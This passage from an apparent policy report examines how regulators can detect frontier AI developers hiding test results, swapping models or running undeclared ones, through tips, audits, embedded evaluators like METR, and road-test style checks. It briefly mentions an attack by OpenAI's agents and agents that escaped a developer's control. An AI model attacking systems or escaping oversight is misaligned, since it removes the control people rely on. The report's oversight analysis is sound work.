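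Restricting access also makes the remaining people easier to identify. If only five employees saw a document, each knows the company would have five suspects. If this halved their willingness to speak, the chance of a report within a year would fall from about 5% to 2.5%.

Equity gives employees a reason to hope that a breach stays hidden. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares loses them if the company fires her, and they lose value if her report causes a scandal. Her colleagues' shares would lose value too, so she may feel that she is hurting her friends. She may also believe that her company is safer than its rivals and that a report would only help those rivals overtake it.

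Such loyalties are likely to be shared across a company, which undermines the assumption that people decide independently. Additional witnesses are of little use if they all stay silent for the same reason. If nobody at nine companies out of ten would ever report, and each employee at the tenth has a 10% chance of reporting each year, the average is still 1%. But with 50 witnesses at each company, the chance of a report from a randomly chosen company is about 10% a year, compared with 39% if everyone decided independently.

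Automation could reduce the number of witnesses further. When AI agents run a test, sort the results and draft the summary, a manager may be the only person who sees both the results and what the summary leaves out. A company that once needed 50 people for this work, and had to consider what each might say, might need five. The agents usually leave logs, which could be good evidence, but someone has to ask for them.

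### What a regulator can do with a tip

A good tip can make up for some of the powers that the AI Office lacks. The office cannot compel engineers to answer questions, but an engineer who has contacted it anonymously may do so voluntarily. In the example of the two biology tests, she could give the March test's name and date and the version of the model. The Commission could then demand those exact results under Article 91, leaving the company little room to choose what to send.

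Officials would still need to confirm what she told them. She might have misunderstood why the company repeated the test, or she might hold a grudge against her manager. The company has a right to answer the allegations, and an anonymous message that it cannot question would be weak support for a large fine. The Commission would want the March results themselves, and if the company denied that they existed, the Commission might need a named witness or a copy of them. California is better placed to confirm such a report because its Attorney General can question other employees under oath.

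A precise request can also expose the whistleblower who prompted it. If only five people knew about the March test, the company would quickly work out that one of them had talked. The AI Office could hide its source by asking for every biology test over six months or by sending the same request to several developers, though either method would give its staff much more to read.

The absence of tips is much harder to interpret. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a developer is breaking a particular rule. If 50 people would know about the breach and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, a year without a tip should lower the officials' estimate to about 13%. If only five people would know, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

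Tips can help an inspector decide where to look, and sometimes provide part of the proof, but they cannot replace inspection because the regulator does not choose which companies they come from. If it investigated only after a tip, it would tend not to investigate the developers that had told the fewest employees what they were doing.

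## Independent auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Outside assessors can examine every company on a schedule, whereas tips come only from companies where somebody decides to speak. Assessors may also have technical skills that the regulator lacks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six outside researchers roughly the same access as its own risk staff.

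### Four kinds of outside assessor

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor sees | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The developer, or a public institute from its own budget | Usually the developer | The model, often only its answers, for a limited time | The developer, which usually influences what becomes public |
| Audit of compliance with the developer's framework | The developer | The developer | Records, policies and unredacted reports | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions |
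| Embedded evaluator | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | The developer | Internal tools, documents and staff, day to day | The developer and, if the contract allows, the public |
| Government inspector on site | The state, perhaps through fees on the industry | The state | Whatever the law allows | The regulator |

Take the developer that got a worrying biological-risk score in March and told the AI Office only about a better one in April. An outsider who tested the model before release might also get a worrying score, but would have no reason to suspect the company already had one. An auditor could find the March test by comparing the company's logs with its reports, but could miss it if they read only the files the company selected. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the result from colleagues that week. A government inspector inside the company might have heard too,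 and could also have legal authority to demand the record. But none of the frontier AI laws in the EU or the American states puts inspectors inside model developers.

Testing before release is the most common arrangement, and it depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

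### The Illinois audit

Illinois SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must check compliance with the act and assess the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and staff meant to keep it compliant.

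The developer chooses and pays the auditor, within limits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. It is unclear whether a separate testing contract counts as a "financial interest". If it does not, a firm could audit a developer that is also its biggest testing client.

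The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a version that preceded the signed act, gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding a year later, and nobody else can easily check the work.

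The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation and the company's explanation for it. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the information they reviewed, so a reader can tell whether the auditors examined test logs or only read policies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Even if those offices ask for further access, the engrossed text lets the company redact the report. But it exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably demand one in an investigation. The text sets no deadline for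 finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

Developers had some influence on these terms. According to The X Radio, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Clearer qualifications probably make the audit better, and a company that has to open its files has a fair interest in how auditors protect them.

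The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the act and its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. An auditor who thinks the promised biology test is too weak has no duty to say so. The audits could still help other states, such as California, where SB 53 requires the same few companies to follow their frameworks. If a company uses one framework for both states, a deviation in the published Illinois report would give California's Attorney General a specific breach to investigate.

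### California's optional system

California has begun to license AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors. The registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as a verification organisation and how the state can suspend or remove one. The agency must consider the auditor's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. Grounds for removal include misrepresentation in audit reports and security lapses. As in Illinois, the company being assessed may pay the auditor, but the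 payment may not depend on the result.

The law expressly does not require developers to undergo an audit. Earlier drafts gave them a strong reason to volunteer. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would originally have been a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and a later draft would have created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor to protect them from lawsuits.

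California's list could still be useful if Illinois accepts it as evidence that an auditor is competent. It could also help if California's legislature later makes audits compulsory, because the state would already have criteria, a registry and a procedure for removing bad auditors.

### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have promised to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty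 in its risk assessment.

The signatory picks its outside evaluators and submits their reports to the AI Office with its Model Report. If it used none, it must explain why. The AI Office can therefore see who did the testing and question an odd choice, which the public usually cannot do.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. This allows testing by evaluators the company didn't hire, although the company sets the criteria for admitting them. Both duties concern tests of the model, and the Code has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company did everything it promised.

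### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, adds no penalty and cannot be enforced in court. The FTC could still bring a deception case against a signatory that falsely told its customers it had passed an independent audit.

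Anthropic has done more to carry out a separate promise to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei made that commitment in September, as a first step, when he called on the industry to slow frontier development. On 15 October, the company announced that it had given six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic told its staff that they could share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

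The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic fears its designs could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

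METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic also has two lower levels of access for evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that evaluators on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty,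 an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

The terms for METR came after difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic accepted much of this, but it is not clear whether METR may interview staff in private, and an engineer may say less about a skipped test if her manager is present.

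OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but does not seem to have announced that any evaluators have started work.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. They report to a regulator that can order the bank to change, and they keep most of what they see confidential. METR can publish more than a bank examiner can, but Anthropic invited it and could presumably end the arrangement.

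METR also has no duty to report a breach to Cal OES or the AI Office. SB 53's whistleblower protections would not cover METR staff who wanted to warn California in confidence, because they are not Anthropic's employees. If California investigated whether Anthropic had skipped a test, however, the Attorney General could question them, and they could be valuable witnesses because they had been on site and their careers did not depend on the company.

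### Hungary's proposal for European teams

Hungary wants the EU to make embedded evaluation compulsory. In October 2026, its government circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, made up of EU experts. They would work alongside developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a dangerous model, according to the Hungarian news site 444. Under the proposal, authorities would vet evaluators and give them security clearance in advance, and a network of national contact points would handle cases in which a company loses control of a model (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

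FAST would combine the daily access of METR's team with the authority of a government inspector. It would need a power of entry that the AI Office lacks, and authority over models still in development, which the AI Act may not cover. The EU could try to make FAST's presence a condition of selling a model in Europe. This would require new legislation and probably provoke a dispute with Washington.

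Existing law might allow a smaller version. A developer whose agents had escaped could offer a binding commitment under Article 93 to admit AI Office-approved evaluators for two years. The Commission could not impose this on a developer with no such case against it.

Other governments have supported stronger evaluation without clearly endorsing Hungary's team. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to working with Canada, the UK and other partners to evaluate and verify advanced models. In November, Calea Europeană reports, Finland and Estonia asked for a European plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. That could mean more testers in Brussels rather than officials inside companies.

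EU leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time at an informal summit in Dublin that month. They agreed only to discuss it again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

On 1 December, the EU's digital ministers met in Brussels, a few days after Amodei published another essay calling for slower development and new laws. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that Amodei's proposals resembled Hungary's, but that voluntary commitments by developers were not enough and governments had to take the lead. He called for the EU to take a common position and seek an international agreement.

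The other ministers quoted from the meeting spoke in more general terms. France's Anne Le Hénanff wanted Europe to help shape the rules even if other regions consider AI safety their own business, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta spoke of a global understanding of new risks. Poland's minister asked for investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, and Germany's said that Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Virkkunen, for the Commission, focused on cybersecurity. Hungary's idea has drawn attention, but there is no public sign yet that it has the majority it would need to become law.

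### What deeper access can reveal

In many outside tests, testers can still only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. Computer scientists call this black-box access. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues explain why such tests miss so much.

A tester can try only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so they may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only with unusual wording. If the model fails, the tester can rarely work out why from its answers alone, and cannot tell whether the company has fixed the cause or only that example.

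White-box access lets the tester examine and alter the model's weights. Like an attacker who has the weights, the tester can then calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing, and learn much sooner how strong the safeguard is.

Casper and colleagues add a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This access may matter most for checking legal compliance, since no test of the model can replace the company's dated records.

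*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) turns similar ideas into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company, including its security, its internal use of models and its decisions.

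| Level | What it offers | Status, according to Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited assessment that relies heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
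| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about what the company says | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, because its team can talk to staff and compare their accounts with internal records. A basic Illinois audit could fall at either of the two lowest levels, depending on how much the auditor considers "reasonably necessary". If Brundage and colleagues are right that AAL-4 is out of reach, no auditor today can assure a regulator that a developer has hidden nothing important.

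The paper also warns that an audit finding can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's rules on who may approve a release. For a safeguard that engineers update every week, the auditor would need automatic monitoring or a fresh check after each major change.

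Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from a larger market for this work. But they say that current audits can establish little, which goes against that interest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. The state requires factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as developers will in Illinois.

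Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old rules. In the other group of 233 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
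- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old rules, so they could check the auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

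Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully under the new rules. Incompetence was therefore probably not the old system's main problem, since these auditors could measure pollution correctly and did so when they no longer lost business for it.

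The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary among plants), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Those plants were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without the rechecks, because a plant could still bribe whichever auditor arrived.

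### What carries over to AI audits

The incentive to report favourably is the part of the Gujarat case that applies most directly to AI audits. Illinois bars auditors from accepting a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer still decides whether to hire them again, so an unfavourable report can lose them next year's contract. The Gujarat auditors faced the same pressure under the old rules.

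A state could copy much of the Gujarat system. Illinois already charges developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, according to The X Radio. It could collect the audit fee the same way, pay the auditors itself and assign them from an approved list, such as the one California is preparing. A second team could then recheck part of each audit.

The less an auditor would lose if caught filing a false report, the stronger the state's rechecks must be. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and would lose that income by reporting a breach. If the state rechecks one audit in five and always recognises a false report, the auditor must stand to lose more than $15 million if caught for honest reporting to be the more profitable choice. Losing its licence would be a large enough penalty for a firm with six such clients, which would lose $18 million in the first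 year. A firm with two such clients would lose only $6 million a year, so the penalty would be large enough only if the firm valued several years of future work.

Rechecking an auditor's work is harder for AI than for smoke. The engineers in Gujarat measured a physical quantity and compared it with a legal limit. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a safeguard was adequate, and a second team's disagreement would be only weak evidence that the first auditor was dishonest.

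Other parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. A second team can check whether a log contains the test that the auditor reported, whether 40 named employees had no access to the weights, or whether a stored version of the model gets the same score under the same conditions. The developer would have to keep that version and the full test set-up, and the auditor would need to keep notes. If Illinois lets companies forbid both notes and copies, its own rechecks will be harder.

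The Gujarat experiment also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so random assignment could separate plants from the audit firms they preferred. With perhaps five or ten large AI developers and a few qualified auditors, random assignment would soon pair the same developers and auditors again. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the audit reports. A frontier developer would have much less reason to change if a truthful audit led to a penalty of at most $1 million.

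### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about capture, in which assessors come to share the interests of the company they assess. Experts told Reuters they doubted the independence of evaluators chosen by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNA. Evaluators may also become friends with company staff after a year in the same office, or hope for a job at the company.

The problem can develop even in a mature profession like financial auditing. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron, which had hidden its debts, collapsed the next year. Congress responded by restricting the other work that auditors can do for companies they audit and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors.

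Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation. They also want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients. METR's right to criticise redactions in public also offers some protection, since readers would notice a dispute, but it does little against an evaluator who gradually stops asking awkward questions.

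A shortage of auditors makes capture more likely. METR has investigated OpenAI and now has a team inside Anthropic. SecureBio wrote virology questions that OpenAI uses and is reviewing Anthropic's biological-risk chapter. If a regulator excluded everyone with ties to a developer, it might have nobody left to appoint. Legal requirements should attract new firms by guaranteeing them work, but demand for audits can grow faster than the supply of skilled auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialists form consortia, but they also worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise.

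Even a team of good people can be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents and would still leave some unread. Krell thought METR's access was better than none, but called it a pilot.

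Random sampling answers part of his objection. If a company skipped 5% of its promised checks, a team of six could examine 60 of the promised checks at random and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was skipped. But if only one of the company's 10,000 test records mattered, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. A small team can therefore detect careless habits, but it is unlikely to find a single buried result unless someone tells it where to look.

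Developers' main objection is security. Every outsider with access to a model or its training methods is another person a thief could deceive or bribe, and may also unintentionally carry ideas to a competitor. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can let auditors work on secure machines without handing over the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on site, under strict confidentiality agreements, or using AI to summarise material that outsiders may not read. The AI summaries would themselves need checking, since the company might control the AI that writes them.

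Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk (CNA). For instance, Anthropic's ban on sharing architectural details could keep METR from judging whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A regulator that received the unredacted report could decide whether such a redaction was reasonable, but METR's readers have to rely on one side's account.

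Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, or 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The same team would cost 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, so the state might reasonably accept a smaller audit of that company.

Delay could cost much more than the auditors' fees. If a new model would raise the company's $20 billion annual revenue by a tenth, holding it back for two weeks of outside testing would postpone about $77 million in revenue. An embedded evaluator can shorten the delay by working while the company trains the model, which leaves fewer questions for the end. Annual compliance audits need not delay a release, but as a result they may not find a skipped test until the model has been on sale for months.

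## Whether a safety floor can bind a developer that intends to deceive

Auditors and embedded evaluators mostly check whether a developer's records are consistent with each other and with its promises, which works well when the records are genuine. A developer that intends to deceive will prepare for this. Its managers know which files an auditor is likely to request and can decide beforehand what those files will contain.

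A developer that intends to deceive may publish a framework, answer requests on time and break a rule only when it expects to keep appearing compliant. Computer scientists call such an actor a "covert adversary". Shavit (2023) applied the term to AI companies in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for checking how they train models.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue in three steps that safety floors, the minimum duties in the frontier AI laws, do not bind this kind of developer:

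1. A safety floor binds a deceptive developer only if someone can detect a breach from evidence the developer does not control.
2. Developers write or select most of the evidence that regulators now receive.
3. A determined developer can keep that evidence consistent.

If all this is true, the laws bind honest developers and catch careless ones, whose records reveal their failures, but miss those that deceive. The sceptic must also assume that regulators get too little outside evidence to expose lies often. Even if most of the evidence comes from developers, a single message or measurement from outside can expose a lie.

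A deceptive developer can weaken the deterrent effect of a severe penalty by spending money to avoid detection. This answers one objection to the first step, that a large fine can deter a company even when the chance of detection is small. Suppose a breach is worth $50 million, the fine is $600 million, and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected fine is $120 million, so the breach loses money on average. If a $5 million cover-up reduces the chance of detection to 4%, the expected fine falls to $24 million and the breach earns $21 million on average. The fine would then have to exceed $1.1 billion to make the breach unprofitable, which is nearly twice the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

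Developers may also doubt that they would pay the maximum fine. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

Penalties can encourage honesty. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated companies that had to declare how they would use an AI system and paid a penalty if the declaration was inaccurate. About 2% of the simulated companies told the truth with no penalty, compared with 91% at the heaviest penalty. The penalties work only if someone independent judges the outcomes, and the paper offers no remedy if the company controls that judgment. The simulation therefore supports the first step of the sceptic's argument as much as it supports heavy fines.

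The objection to the second step is stronger, because much of the relevant evidence already lies outside the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Customers keep the answers a model gave them, cloud companies keep bills, and employees remember meetings. But each knows only part of what happened. A bank's records can show that a model gave it a dangerous answer, but not that the developer skipped a test. Regulators also have no routine access to most of this evidence, and the AI Office can send its Article 91 requests only to the model's provider. Legislators could change that, so the second step is true of the present system but may not stay true.

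Maintaining a lie is harder than the third step implies. A made-up test result has to agree with the computer logs, the dates on staff messages and the behaviour of the model itself. Each further question could produce a contradiction, and everyone who helps with the lie could later testify about it. Leaving out a genuine result is much easier, because the remaining records are all true and already agree with one another. The sceptic therefore has a stronger case about omissions than about forgeries.

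### Hidden tests, swapped models and undeclared models

How well the argument holds depends on what the developer is hiding.

Suppose a developer runs a biological-risk test five times with slightly different instructions and reports only the most reassuring result. If the model has a 30% chance of scoring below the danger threshold on each run, the developer has an 83% chance of getting at least one such score. Every number in its report will be true. Customers will notice nothing, and there will be no incident to report. But an engineer could reveal the other four runs, an auditor could find them in the logs, and the AI Office could repeat the test on the released model. Lawmakers could also require developers to register each test before running it, so that a missing result would be noticeable. Leading medical journals have required this for clinical trials since 2005, partly because drug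 companies tended to publish only the trials with favourable results.

A developer could give the AI Office a version of its model that it has trained to forget dangerous biology, while using a more capable version under the same name. The officials' test would then accurately describe the wrong model. If customers use the more capable version, officials can open an ordinary account and compare its answers with those of the version they received. If only the company's researchers use it, outsiders can't compare the two this way, but an engineer who runs the company's servers or an evaluator with access to them could still expose the switch.

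The hardest developer to catch is one that trains a powerful model, uses it for its own research and never declares it. The AI Office can't ask for tests of a model it has never heard of, and an auditor who starts from the company's list of models won't find one left off it. But employees may know about the model, and a victim may discover it if it escapes. Training also requires a great deal of computing power and electricity, which someone outside the company may be able to measure.

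| Channel | Hidden test results | Swapped model | Undeclared internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the developer | Only if it answers truthfully, or officials can check the answer | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The regulator's own tests | Yes, if it can repeat the test | Only if it also tests the version in use | No |
| Customers | No | Possibly, if they use the swapped version | No |
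| Incident reports and victims | No | Only if something goes wrong | Only if something goes wrong |
| Employees | Yes, if they know about the other results | Yes, if they run the model | Yes, though few may know |
| Yearly auditor | Yes, with full access to test logs | Yes, with access to the servers | Unlikely without computing records |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, with full access to test logs | Yes, with access to the servers | Possibly, unless the company restricts access |
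| Outside measurements of computing power | Unlikely, because a test uses little | Unlikely | Yes, if the measurements are complete |

The law may not cover an undeclared model. A recital of the EU AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act might still cover a secret model that a company used to write the code for its commercial chatbot, but officials would have to know about the model to argue this.

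### Volkswagen and the road tests

Volkswagen deceived American regulators for nearly a decade with cars that behaved differently during tests. It sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017).

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which it applies for with its own test results and a signed statement. In the standard test, the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog.

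The company admitted the details in a statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice published with its plea agreement. Engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked. The following year, one of them approved an improvement that checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because a car being tested on rollers drives straight ahead.

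Employees of an engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen also helped design the software. If 50 people had known about it and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the disclosure formula would have given a 98% chance of a report by early 2014. Yet the first warning came from outside researchers. The case suggests that colleagues who share a project and an employer may be far less likely to speak up than the formula assumes.

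The official checks failed because they all used conditions that Volkswagen's software recognised. According to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), the EPA required manufacturers to test cars after sale and tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found the problem. European governments relied more on their own tests before a car went on sale, and they missed it too. Even if the EPA had tested a thousand cars a year on its laboratory rollers, they would probably all have passed.

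Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. A BMW met the limits, but two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal amount, according to the ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*.

After the researchers published their results in March 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator asked Volkswagen to explain them. For more than 18 months, employees blamed innocent technical faults. They also told regulators that a software update would improve the cars, but the update helped the cars recognise tests. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean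 Air Act Violations*. The agencies had by then made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without one.

The Volkswagen case is evidence against relying on heavy fines alone. In April 2014, employees briefed a supervisor on the substantial fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software, but the concealment continued. The EPA had also caught manufacturers using similar devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973. The scandal eventually cost the company more than $34 billion, according to the ICCT.

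But a deceiver can be caught even when its records are consistent. A small team testing three cars produced evidence that Volkswagen could not explain, and the company could not maintain its story as the questions became more precise. The settlement then required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment the team had used. In Europe, road tests finally brought diesel emissions within the limits across the industry, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025).

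AI regulators could copy the road tests that exposed Volkswagen by testing models in conditions the developer cannot predict, for example through ordinary customer accounts. This would work best against a developer that gave regulators a different model from the one its customers use. It would not work for an undeclared internal model, because nobody outside the company can buy access to it, whereas the researchers could obtain a Volkswagen and drive it. Volkswagen also made excuses for 18 months, and an AI developer that delayed for that long might have replaced the model before regulators got an answer.

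### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a secret weapons programme. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. The British government told Parliament in November 1991 that the IAEA's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of this material (Hansard, 1991). The inspectors may have checked the declared material correctly, but Iraq was doing the secret work with material it had not declared.

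*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal all its nuclear work and gave the IAEA much wider powers of inspection.

The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings with no equipment. At another site, Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim to make transformers there. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable in a weapon.

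Inspectors followed the magnets to a military camp, but Iraqi officials kept them out for three days and the magnets disappeared. When intelligence located the equipment again, the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. While officials argued with them at the gate, two team members climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Other inspectors chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying equipment.

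On 7 July, Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It denied any weapons work until October, after inspectors had seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq generally admitted activities only after inspections had exposed them. The IAEA eventually found nuclear activity at thirty sites, of which Iraq had declared one, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

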